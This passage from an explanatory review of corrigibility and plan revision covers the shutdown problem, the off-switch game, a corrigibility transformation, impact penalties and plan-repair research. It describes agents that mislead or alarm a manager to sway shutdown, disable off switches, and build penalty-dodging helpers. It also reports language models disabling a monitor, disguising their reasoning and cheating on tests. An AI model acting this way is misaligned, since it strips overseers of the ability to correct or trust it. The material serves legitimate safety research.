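An agent that maximises a score has a reason to violate all four, because it will usually score less if someone turns it off or changes what it maximises. Penalising deception doesn't remove this reason, and Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it competes with the heating coil.

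A simpler case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Unless someone presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal. The first difficulty is choosing how much the agent should value being shut down.

Suppose the distributor's agent expects 10 points from a normal week, and the manager has an even chance of pressing the button. If a shutdown is worth 4 points, the agent expects 7. By giving up one point of a normal week's score to mislead the manager, it could reduce the chance of a shutdown to 10 per cent and expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4, or 8.5. If a shutdown is worth 16, the agent expects 13, but it could expect 15.3 by giving up the same point to alarm the manager enough to raise the chance to 90 per cent.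 One of these tricks will raise the agent's expected score unless a shutdown is worth close to 10.

That figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change, so a method called utility indifference keeps adjusting the value of a shutdown so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this method has two faults. One is that the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of score to make sure that the machines it controls also obey a shutdown, because the adjustment makes up for whatever it would lose if they kept running.

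The agent may also arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a shutdown is 10. The adjustment makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 however the coin lands.

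Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of a normal goal and a shutdown goal is enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the task easier by requiring good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

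### When an uncertain agent keeps its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a reason to want correction. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6, because the good act goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

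0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − *e*.

This is more than 0.2 when *e* is below 0.4. The right to be corrected is then worth 0.4 − *e*, or 0.3 if the human errs one time in ten.

More generally, if the robot thinks the act is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and waiting is worth *p* − *e*. The robot should wait if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game similarly, using one probability for the agent's belief and another for the human's rationality.

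In their own version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the act's value follows a bell curve and that the human errs less often when more is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait again grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

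The same arithmetic applies to unreliable principals. A manager who decides by tossing a coin has an *e* of 0.5, so waiting is worth only 0.1 and the agent does better to act. Suppose instead that the manager errs 10 per cent of the time, but an impostor sends 20 per cent of the replies and always gives the wrong answer. The overall error rate is then 28 per cent, and waiting is still worthwhile. If the impostor sends 40 per cent of the replies, the error rate rises to 46 per cent and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Securing the channel therefore also preserves the agent's reason to accept correction.

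Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident agent is hard to correct. Too much uncertainty makes an agent ineffective, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

A more serious objection is that the robot already wants what the human wants. In *defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the work described below, Hudson argues that corrigibility is of little use if it appears only once an agent is aligned, since people most need to correct an agent that has the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Such an agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants provide more of it and be willing to learn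 which, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Even a well-meaning robot may not stay correctable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in other ways, it may disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a case where only the human knows her preferences and only the AI knows how good its proposals are.

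The original game also covers a single decision, whereas a revision budget covers many. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch, but it leaves the repeated game for future work.

### A goal that accepts updates

The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates sent through designated channels. The agent doesn't have to share its principal's goals.

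Suppose an agent scores 10 points for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent can detour to a button that disables these requests, but it loses one point for doing so. If this score is its only reward, it will take the direct path and refuse any request. If its designers forbid refusals, it will take the detour. If they reward it for shutting down, it may walk back and forth over the tile until a request comes.

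Hudson's construction lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and gives no weight to anything later. The reward is the total score it could expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused all requests, even if it actually chooses to accept them. A small bonus for being willing to accept breaks the tie between accepting and refusing. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows.

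| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent's best choice is now to take the direct path and accept any request. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none comes.

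Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, and that no other corrigible goal does better as judged by the original goal. The agent also has no incentive to prevent someone from interrupting an action halfway through. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The performance comparison also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, except that some goals may be more likely to persist. Preventing requests must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it would have no reason to avoid it. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates, but requires a list of the actions that would create uncorrectable ones.

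Hudson tested the idea in a small grid world like this one, training each type of agent 64 times. When the agent crossed the tile, a request came 90 per cent of the time. In two versions of the world, the transformed agents accepted a shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of tests, while agents trained in other ways did so in less than 10 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse requests disabled the channel instead in 63 and 80 per cent of tests.

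In a second grid world, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. In one version, transformed agents accepted the update in 98 per cent of tests, compared with 5 per cent for ordinarily trained agents. Agents that received a large reward for being updated accepted at almost the same rate, but often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and trigger the update.

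The third experiment used three language models and programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt also included instructions for disabling the monitor, the models disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When they were given the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated on 92 per cent of tasks.

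Hudson gave the language models the transformed goal only in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would instil it reliably. This matters because the construction lets the agent refuse corrections, and if training failed and left it with the original goal, it could do so without penalty. A commenter on *defining corrigible and useful goals* also objects that estimating the score under refusal requires many training steps with an agent that isn't yet corrigible, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replies that starting from a model that already understands the world would shorten this stage, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for any method.

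The designated channels are also a weak point. The transformed agent may still resist changes sent by other routes. This helps against impostors, but Hudson warns that the people who control the designated channels could redirect an agent from a goal that benefits society to one that serves private interests.

### Why today's order overrides yesterday's

Suppose the manager tells the agent on Monday to deliver the hospital's fish every Thursday, and on Tuesday to deliver it on Fridays instead. Nearly everyone would expect a correctable agent to deliver on Friday. Explaining why is surprisingly hard, and Max Harms, who has written a series of essays on corrigibility, lists it as an open question.

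The reason to follow Tuesday's order over Monday's can't be that only the present manager exists to give orders. Every order is in the past by the time the agent carries it out, so an agent that obeyed only the present manager would do nothing. The manager often knows more on Tuesday, but that isn't a sufficient reason either. People forget things, and a manager who has forgotten something is still in charge. The manager will probably know even more on Wednesday, so the same argument would let the agent put off Tuesday's order until then.

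A better answer is that the manager can know about Monday's order when giving Tuesday's, but not the reverse. Lawyers have a similar principle, that a later law repeals a conflicting earlier one, and sometimes justify it by assuming that the legislature knew of the earlier law and meant to replace it. But the agent should deliver on Friday even if the manager has forgotten Monday's order.

One could also say that the agent serves the manager as a person who persists over time, rather than as they are on any particular day. This fits how people talk about working for someone, but it invites the agent to ask which order the manager really wants. An agent that acts on its own estimate of the manager's wishes needs orders only as evidence of those wishes, and it will stop following them once it is sure enough, like the robot that is 99 per cent sure.

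The most convincing answer is that a correctable agent must eventually let a later order override an earlier one. If earlier orders always took precedence, the manager could never correct a mistaken one. An agent that gave all orders equal weight would be almost as bad, since a manager who had ordered Thursday deliveries for 50 weeks would have to order Friday deliveries 51 times to change the agent's mind.

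A corrigible agent doesn't have to accept a correction at once, because every agent takes some time to respond. The distributor's agent could accept changes only at noon and still be corrigible, as long as nothing the manager might need to stop becomes permanent before then. Letting instructions to stop take effect immediately would be safer still.

This leaves open whether a manager can order the agent to ignore later orders. A manager who tends to panic might say on Monday, "Don't let me move the hospital again this week." If the agent obeyed absolutely, the manager would gain a precommitment but be unable to correct the agent until Sunday. The manager could instead ask the agent to require a colleague's agreement before any such move, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid the lock-in.

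### The value of keeping a choice open

How long a correction can safely wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Economists have studied a related problem since 1974. That year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to make a choice that can't be undone, even if they don't mind risk. The extra value of being able to decide later is called option value.

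Suppose the distributor's agent has a lorry reserved and can release it on Tuesday for a £200 refund. On Wednesday the agent will learn whether the ship has docked. There is a 40 per cent chance that it has, in which case the lorry will earn £400. If it has not, the agent can still release the lorry that day for a £150 refund.

An agent that had to decide now would compare £200 with 0.4 × £400 = £160 and release the lorry. But waiting until Wednesday is worth

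0.4 × £400 + 0.6 × £150 = £250.

The option to decide later adds £90 to the value of keeping the lorry, enough to make keeping it the better choice.

Suppose instead that the agent could release the lorry on Tuesday and, if the ship docked, hire another on Wednesday for £200. Releasing it would then be worth £200 + 0.4 × (£400 − £200) = £280, which is better than waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only if a replacement costs more than £275. When a choice can be undone but not for free, the agent's decision therefore depends on how much undoing it would cost.

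Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also connect waiting to information. Their robot waits because it learns from the human's decision whether the act is good, and free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. If the agent would learn nothing by Wednesday, it should release the lorry on Tuesday. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, such as a crate of fish thawing while the agent waits for the manager to reply.

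### Penalties for closing off the future

Calculating an option value requires knowing which choices might matter later. Some researchers have instead tried to penalise any action that closes off possibilities. The crudest penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return the world to its starting state, so after one irreversible act, further damage does not increase the penalty.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more gradual measure, relative reachability. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses. In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, even randomly chosen ones. It counts gains as well as losses, so it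 also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. Hudson suggests that such work could complement the corrigibility transformation, because an agent that accepts every correction may still do serious damage before anyone can request one, or may disable its off switch by accident.

The effect of these penalties depends heavily on what the agent compares the world with. If it uses the starting state, it has a reason to prevent ordinary changes by other people, such as patients eating the fish. If it uses what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own success. After earning its reward for rescuing fish from a broken freezer, it could avoid the penalty by putting the fish back to spoil. Comparing each step with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but it also removes a reason to repair damage from earlier steps. The agent could also avoid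 the penalty by building a helper that does the harmful work while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

An agent that prefers flexibility can also keep the wrong options open. *Corrigibility thoughts I* imagines an agent that makes paperclips and whose operators will almost certainly switch it to making staples. One investment would let it score 100 at whichever task it ends up with. Another would let it score 101 on paperclips, or anything from −1,000,000 to −999,000 on staples. The second allows a wider range of outcomes, so an agent that valued flexibility for its own sake might choose it, which would be disastrous after the switch. To avoid this, the agent has to care at least a little about the goals it may later receive. Similarly, the distributor's agent should keep open the changes that the manager or the hospital is likely to want, rather than as many changes as possible.

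### Revising an agent's work while it runs

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies reversibility to language-model agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. Research on plan repair, by contrast, usually keeps the goal fixed while the surroundings change. The paper sorts an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | What the agent can do about the effect | Example |
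|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the action doesn't change the outside world | Reading the river report |
| Reversible | Undo it exactly | Creating a draft plan, which it can delete |
| Compensable | Make up for it acceptably, at a cost | Booking a lorry, which it can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing affordable | Making a payment that has settled |

Zhai and colleagues' main claim is that an agent can be only as flexible as its actions are reversible. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action already taken, the agent has to compensate for that action, whatever planning method it uses. If the instruction conflicts with an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the agent can't fully satisfy it. The claim follows directly from the definitions, so the proof adds little, but it identifies a limit that a more capable model won't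 remove. They recommend changing the tools instead, by adding ways to cancel or by postponing irreversible steps.

Real actions are harder to classify than their scheme suggests. It gives each action a fixed class, but a delivery becomes harder to undo as the week goes on. They also measure a task's reversibility by the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from this a minimum number of costly actions. That inference fails if an agent rarely uses its riskier tools.

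Zhai and colleagues' algorithm, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything from that point on where it can, and replans. They prove that no other rollback point costs less, assuming that going back further always costs more. But the proof compares only rollbacks to a single point in time. If the conflicting action was the first of five bookings and the other four are still useful, cancelling only the first could be cheaper than undoing all five.

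They tested the algorithm on planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, using simulated tools. The new instruction always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
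|---|---|---|
| Knows it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Starts again from scratch | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Receives it and carries on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 1.99 | 0 |

The difference in quality between the Absorber and starting again could be due to chance, but the Absorber discarded far less work. It didn't save computation, however, since it processed about 137,000 tokens (units of text) per run, compared with 117,000 for starting again. It also discarded few steps partly because the agent in this test usually had only one action to undo.

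The Absorber's advantage over simply telling the agent and letting it carry on is less certain. When Zhai and colleagues divided the results by the share of idempotent and reversible tools, the Absorber scored higher at only one of four levels. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, compared with 2.08 for ignoring the instruction and 2.48 for starting again. With GPT-4o-mini, its advantage over carrying on almost disappeared.

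Zhai and colleagues also varied when the instruction arrived, but they used a simple scripted program instead of a language model. The later the instruction came, the more steps both the Absorber and a full restart discarded. When it came after the program had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions, every method produced results of similar quality. This illustrates their claim but is weak evidence about real agents, because the program's behavior was scripted in advance.

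### When a remaining revision is worth little

A revision budget shows how many changes the agent may still make, but not what those changes could achieve. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the distributor's agent will find a reason to move the hospital's delivery, and that moving it would be worth £300 before the cost of undoing the current arrangements. An unused revision is then worth

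0.2 × (£300 − cost of undoing),

or nothing if undoing costs more than £300. On Monday, when undoing is free, the revision is worth £60. On Wednesday, after the hospital has arranged staff and the distributor has hired a lorry, undoing might cost £240, and the revision is worth £12. By Thursday evening the patients have eaten the fish. The agent may still have a revision left, but it has nothing to use it on.

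The same is true of the manager's corrections. Exempting them from the cap protects nobody if the order to cancel the lettuce arrives after people have eaten it. Even an order to stop may need preparation, because its effects depend on what the agent is doing. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first spend days taking the building down.

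The distributor therefore gains more from a review just before the lorry is loaded than from an extra revision it can use at any time. It could also load the lorry as late as possible while still getting the fish to the hospital by six, which would give the agent and the manager more time to notice a mistake.

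## Planning models and simulations of when to replan

Reviewing the plan just before loading the lorry takes the distributor's agent time. If it finds a problem, it must still choose between patching the plan, making a new one and giving up. Planning researchers have studied how often to review a plan by running simple agents in artificial worlds. To study how much of a plan to change, they have compared planning programs on the same disrupted problems and, most recently, worked out the best choice mathematically.

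### Bold and cautious agents

Many experiments on reviewing plans use Tileworld, a grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear, so a plan can fail before the agent completes it. The experimenter controls how fast the grid changes and how the agent decides when to think. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described the system in *Introducing The Tileworld* and proposed that the best strategy for deciding when to think depends largely on the environment.

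In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish each plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step. A bold agent spends less time planning but may walk all the way to a hole that no longer exists, while a cautious agent notices at once when the hole it is heading for closes or a nearer one opens. Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's score depended on both how fast the world changed and how often the agent reconsidered.

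Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge made the same comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, using a grid 20 squares wide where an agent scored 10 points for each hole it reached. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one opened every 60 to 240 ticks. They varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and planning time from zero to four steps.

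When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world ran about 28 times as fast as the agent. At that speed, an average hole lasts about 21 of the agent's moves and a new one opens about every five moves, so a bold agent on a ten-move trip ignores about two new holes. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is harder to explain, because replanning that takes no time shouldn't put a cautious agent at a disadvantage. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it fits the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change.

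When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most. It replanned after every move, so it spent about four fifths of its time planning.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a larger experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination (7,854 in total). The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

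The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, though not by a huge margin. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, peaked, and then shrank. At a rate of 20, the difference was seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference was at most about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

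Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. A slow world offers few new options, and the agent usually has time to consider them all, so ignoring some saves little time. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking reduces performance more, but so do missed opportunities, because the agent can complete a smaller share of its tasks and needs to succeed at each one it attempts. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at almost everything.

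Commitment was a disadvantage for Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent when planning took no time, but it never became one in Pollack's experiment. One likely reason is that Pollack's agents lost time whenever they stopped to think. Another is that even the most committed agent could interrupt its plan for an important option. Pollack also found that raising commitment above a certain level made no further difference, and neither did lowering it below a certain level. A designer may therefore not need to choose the level very precisely.

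### Agents that decide when to reconsider

Bold and cautious agents follow a rule that their designer fixed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to reconsider. They adapted a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats thinking as an action, worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds what is lost by the delay. Suppose a ten-minute review has a one-in-ten chance of finding the distributor a saving of £300. Its expected benefit is £30, so the agent should do the review only if a ten-minute delay costs less than £30.

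At each step, the adaptive agent observes the world and updates its beliefs. It then either takes the next action in its plan or stops to choose a goal and plan again. In Tileworld, it reconsiders when

distance to its current hole > average distance to a square ÷ number of new holes.

The agent can't see when or where new holes open without reconsidering, so it estimates their number from the average rate at which they open and the time since it last reconsidered. Suppose the average square is ten moves away and the agent is heading for a hole four moves away. If it estimates that two holes have opened, it compares 4 with 10/2, or 5, and keeps going. If it estimates three, it compares 4 with 10/3, or about 3.3, and reconsiders, because one of the new holes is probably nearer.

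When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both fixed agents no matter how fast the world changed. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves. It reconsidered more often when the world changed faster.

More surprisingly, the agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world changes more while the agent is planning, so its new plan goes out of date sooner. But their Tileworld rule doesn't account for the time lost to planning, although their general theory does. An agent that accounted for it might well reconsider less often when planning was slow.

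Schut and Wooldridge also told the agent how often holes opened and kept that rate constant, whereas the distributor's agent would have to estimate how often bridges close. The rule measures everything in squares, so a designer would have to replace it for tasks where distance isn't what matters.

### How far a new plan departs from the old one

Once an agent decides to change its plan, it can adapt the existing one or start again. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two approaches and argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one. It measured closeness by counting added and dropped actions, the same count Tewari later used for the revision price. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that Fox and colleagues borrowed the word "stability" from control theory.

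Their repair program produced plans closer to the original than replanning did, and could produce them more efficiently. Tewari reports one set of runs on DriverLog, a standard group of planning problems about drivers, lorries and parcels, in which repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. Changes to the first step leave other people the least time to adjust. Repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

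A planner that replans from scratch does not favor the old plan's choices. If two routes are equally good, it may switch to the one it didn't pick before. Much of the disruption can therefore come from changes that don't improve the plan.

Repair isn't always faster, however. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that adapting a plan is no easier in the worst case than making a new one, and that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder. Fox and colleagues found only that repair was faster with their program on their test problems.

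The distance between plans is also a poor guide to who relies on the parts that change. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested this on 48 problems set in an automated warehouse. Forklifts and transports carried packages to packers, but packages fell off at random and vehicles broke down. After each disruption, a planner made three new plans: one that ignored the old plan, one that kept as many of the old actions as possible, and one that kept as many commitments between agents as possible, such as delivering a given package to a given packer.

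The plans that kept the most actions generally broke the most commitments. This was partly because the few actions they changed could be the ones other agents depended on, and partly because an action they kept might no longer fulfill a commitment once the world had changed. For example, the distributor could keep nine of its ten stops and still fail the hospital, or rearrange five stops that nobody had prepared for without letting anyone down.

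Preserving actions was also by far the slowest method, while ignoring the old plan was orders of magnitude faster than either alternative. This doesn't contradict Fox and colleagues, because Talamadupula and colleagues' planner searched from scratch each time and treated similarity to the old plan as an extra goal, instead of adapting that plan.

Talamadupula and colleagues derived the commitments from the old plan and weighted them equally. In practice, some would matter far more than others, and some would matter to nobody. Their result is still a good reason to base a revision penalty on broken commitments where the agent can identify them, and to use plan distance only where it can't.

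### When to repair, replan or abandon

Fox and colleagues showed that repair can preserve more of a plan, but not when an agent should prefer it. Tewari's model answers this by comparing three payoffs. Let *V* be the value of the best plan available after the disruption, *W* the value of abandoning the goal (for example, by handing the problem to a human), and σ the price per unit of plan distance. Then

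repair = *V* − loss of quality − cost of repair − σ × distance moved by repair,

replan = *V* − cost of replanning − σ × distance moved by replanning,

abandon = *W*.

Repair takes more effort, loses more quality and changes the plan more as the damage *d*, the share of the remaining steps affected, grows. Making a new plan takes the same effort however much of the old one survives. Repair is therefore better below some level of damage and replanning is better above it, unless replanning takes so much effort that repair is always better.

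For example, suppose a plan has 20 steps left. Replanning costs 4 and moves the plan by 0.6 per step, or 12 in total. Repair costs 4*d*, loses 6*d* in quality and moves the plan by 0.4*d* per step, or 8*d* in total. Repair then costs 10*d* + 8σ*d* altogether and replanning costs 4 + 12σ, so the agent should switch to replanning at

*d* = (4 + 12σ)/(10 + 8σ).

The table adds the option of abandoning, with *V* set at 30 and *W* at 20.

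| Price σ | Damage at which replanning overtakes repair | Value of replanning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 26 | Repair up to 0.40, then replan |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 23 | Repair up to 0.58, then replan |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 17 | Repair up to 0.63, then abandon |
| 1.5 | never | 8 | Repair up to 0.45, then abandon |

A moderate penalty for changing its plan makes the agent patch the plan for longer. A high penalty rules out replanning but also heavily penalizes large repairs, so the agent gives up sooner. At a penalty of 1.5, it hands the problem to the manager when less than half the plan is damaged.

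This may be what the manager wants. But the model doesn't apply the penalty to abandoning a commitment, and cancelling the supermarket's delivery leaves its staff just as idle as moving it would. Whoever sets *W* has to subtract that harm from it, or the agent will treat cancelling as a way to avoid the penalty.

A fixed penalty for any revision applies equally to repair and replanning, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It only makes both less attractive relative to abandoning the goal or leaving the plan alone.

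### How damage spreads through a plan

The damage a fault does to a plan can vary greatly with how the steps depend on each other. If each of 20 steps depends on the one before, a fault in the first step puts all 20 in doubt, while a fault in the last affects only that step. If every step is equally likely to fail, a fault affects an average of 10.5 steps, or just over half the plan.

Now suppose the distributor divides the work among four lorries, each with a chain of five steps. A single fault affects at most five steps and on average three. Tewari's general formula for the average number of steps affected is

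1 + *R*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. It gives 1 + 190/20 = 10.5 for the single chain and 1 + 40/20 = 3 for the four lorries.

In the example with no penalty on distance, replanning is best when a fault affects more than eight steps. For the single chain, that means a fault in any of the first 12 steps. A penalty of 0.25 reduces this to the first nine. With four lorries, repair is always better, even with no penalty. Arranging work in parallel can therefore make a plan steadier without any limit on revisions.

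These figures overstate the damage when the agent can find a substitute for the broken step. If a second bridge gets the lorry across the river in time, the later stops can go ahead as planned.

An agent may also have to spend time finding out how bad the damage is, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change its decision. Suppose there is no penalty for distance and the damage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. Repair would cost 2 or 6, an average of 4, and replanning would also cost 4. An agent that measured the damage first could repair at 0.2 and replan at 0.6, for an average of 3, so measuring is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. If the damage were 0.6 or 0.8, the agent should replan in both cases and needn't measure. Always replanning is therefore a sensible rule where disruptions are reliably severe and a new plan is still worth making.

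### When a new plan costs almost nothing

Language models can write a new plan with little computation. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, repairing a plan used more tokens than writing a new one.

Suppose the penalty for replanning in the 20-step example falls from 4 to 0. If distance carries no penalty either, the agent should replan after any damage, because repair still carries a penalty of 10*d*. A fresh plan is at least as good as a patched one, since the planner could have chosen the patched plan if it were best. The agent's only remaining reason to keep the old plan is that other people have relied on it. Bratman gives two reasons for stable plans, the lack of time to deliberate and the need to coordinate, and making replanning easy removes only the first.

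William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan depend on the presence of other agents. Tewari derives this from explicit assumptions, with one exception: the agent may as well make small repairs if they are also free and lose no quality.

In the example, a price of 0.25 still gives the agent some reason to repair, but the point at which it switches to replanning drops from 0.58 to 0.25. To keep the switch at 0.58, the distributor would have to raise the price to about 0.8. A price that kept an agent steady when planning was expensive may therefore fail to do so after an upgrade to a cheaper planner, even though the supermarket's costs haven't changed. But if the old price already reflected the harm to other people, the extra revisions are worth making and the distributor doesn't need to raise the price.

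### Why some inertia pays

So far the agent has had to respond to a single disruption. When disruptions keep coming and the plan still works, it can also keep the plan. Suppose a closed road adds £10 a day to a delivery round with five days left, and any change to the round costs £60. Keeping the round costs an extra £50, so the agent should not change it, even though it would never choose that round if it were starting again. If a second closure raises the extra cost to £20 a day, keeping the round costs an extra £100, and the agent should change it.

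Tewari proves that the best policy is to tolerate small mismatches between the plan and the world, provided that every revision has at least some minimum cost and the goal is worth pursuing. Economists call this hysteresis. If revisions had no cost, the agent would lose nothing by correcting every mismatch immediately. If the cost of mismatches also grows at least as fast as the cost of repairs, the best policy is a simple threshold.

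Tewari also solved the model numerically for 25 random settings. Raising the cost of revision never reduced the range of mismatches the agent should tolerate. In 22 of them, more frequent disruptions widened that range, because a repaired plan would soon be out of date again.

Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, by contrast, reconsidered more often as its world changed faster. The two models represent change differently. A change in Tileworld may open a nearer hole, which the agent can use only if it reconsiders, whereas disruptions in Tewari's model only make the plan worse, and correcting it incurs a penalty. A delivery agent faces both kinds of change, so it might do best to check for new information more often in a week with frequent changes but require a larger benefit before it alters the published plan.

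Repeated repairs can also leave a plan awkward and hard to adapt, as repeated patches can with software. Tewari calls this patch debt and measures it by the number of repairs since the agent last made a new plan. Each repair adds to the effort of running the plan. If this added effort eventually exceeds the effort saved by repairing instead of replanning, the agent should make a new plan. But some repairs simplify a plan, and counting repairs would treat these as adding to the debt.

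### Replacing a machine after a set number of repairs

Maintenance engineers have a rule that limits the number of repairs. K. S. Park (1979) and Toshio Nakagawa (1981) studied policies that replace a machine at its *k*-th repair. These policies assume minimal repairs, which get the machine running again but leave it as worn as before.

Suppose a new machine costs £1,000 and a repair costs £100. The machine runs for 12 months before its first failure, then for 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 months before each of the next five. Replacing it at the first failure costs £1,000 for 12 months of use, or £83 a month. Waiting until the third failure means paying for two repairs, so the total is £1,200 for 30 months, or £40 a month. The monthly cost is lowest, at £35, if the owner replaces the machine at the fifth failure, and it is higher again at the sixth.

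This is literally a revision budget, and the owner can calculate the right number because failures become more frequent with wear. But changing a delivery plan twice on Tuesday doesn't make the bridge more likely to close on Thursday, so the number of past changes is little help in judging whether the next one is worthwhile. Patch debt makes the count somewhat relevant, but in Tewari's model, when the agent should rebuild also depends on how badly the plan currently fits the world.

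The two budgets also have opposite effects when they run out. The owner replaces the machine, while an agent that has used up its changes must keep its plan. A rule for plans modelled on machine maintenance would require a new plan after four patches, so it would cause the most disruption when the budget ran out. Tewari points out that a replacement machine doesn't inconvenience anyone by being different from the old one.

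Other maintenance policies repair a machine if the estimated repair cost is below a limit and replace it otherwise. This threshold rule is closer to what Tewari recommends for plans. It requires a new estimate after every failure, whereas a limit on the number of repairs requires only a count.

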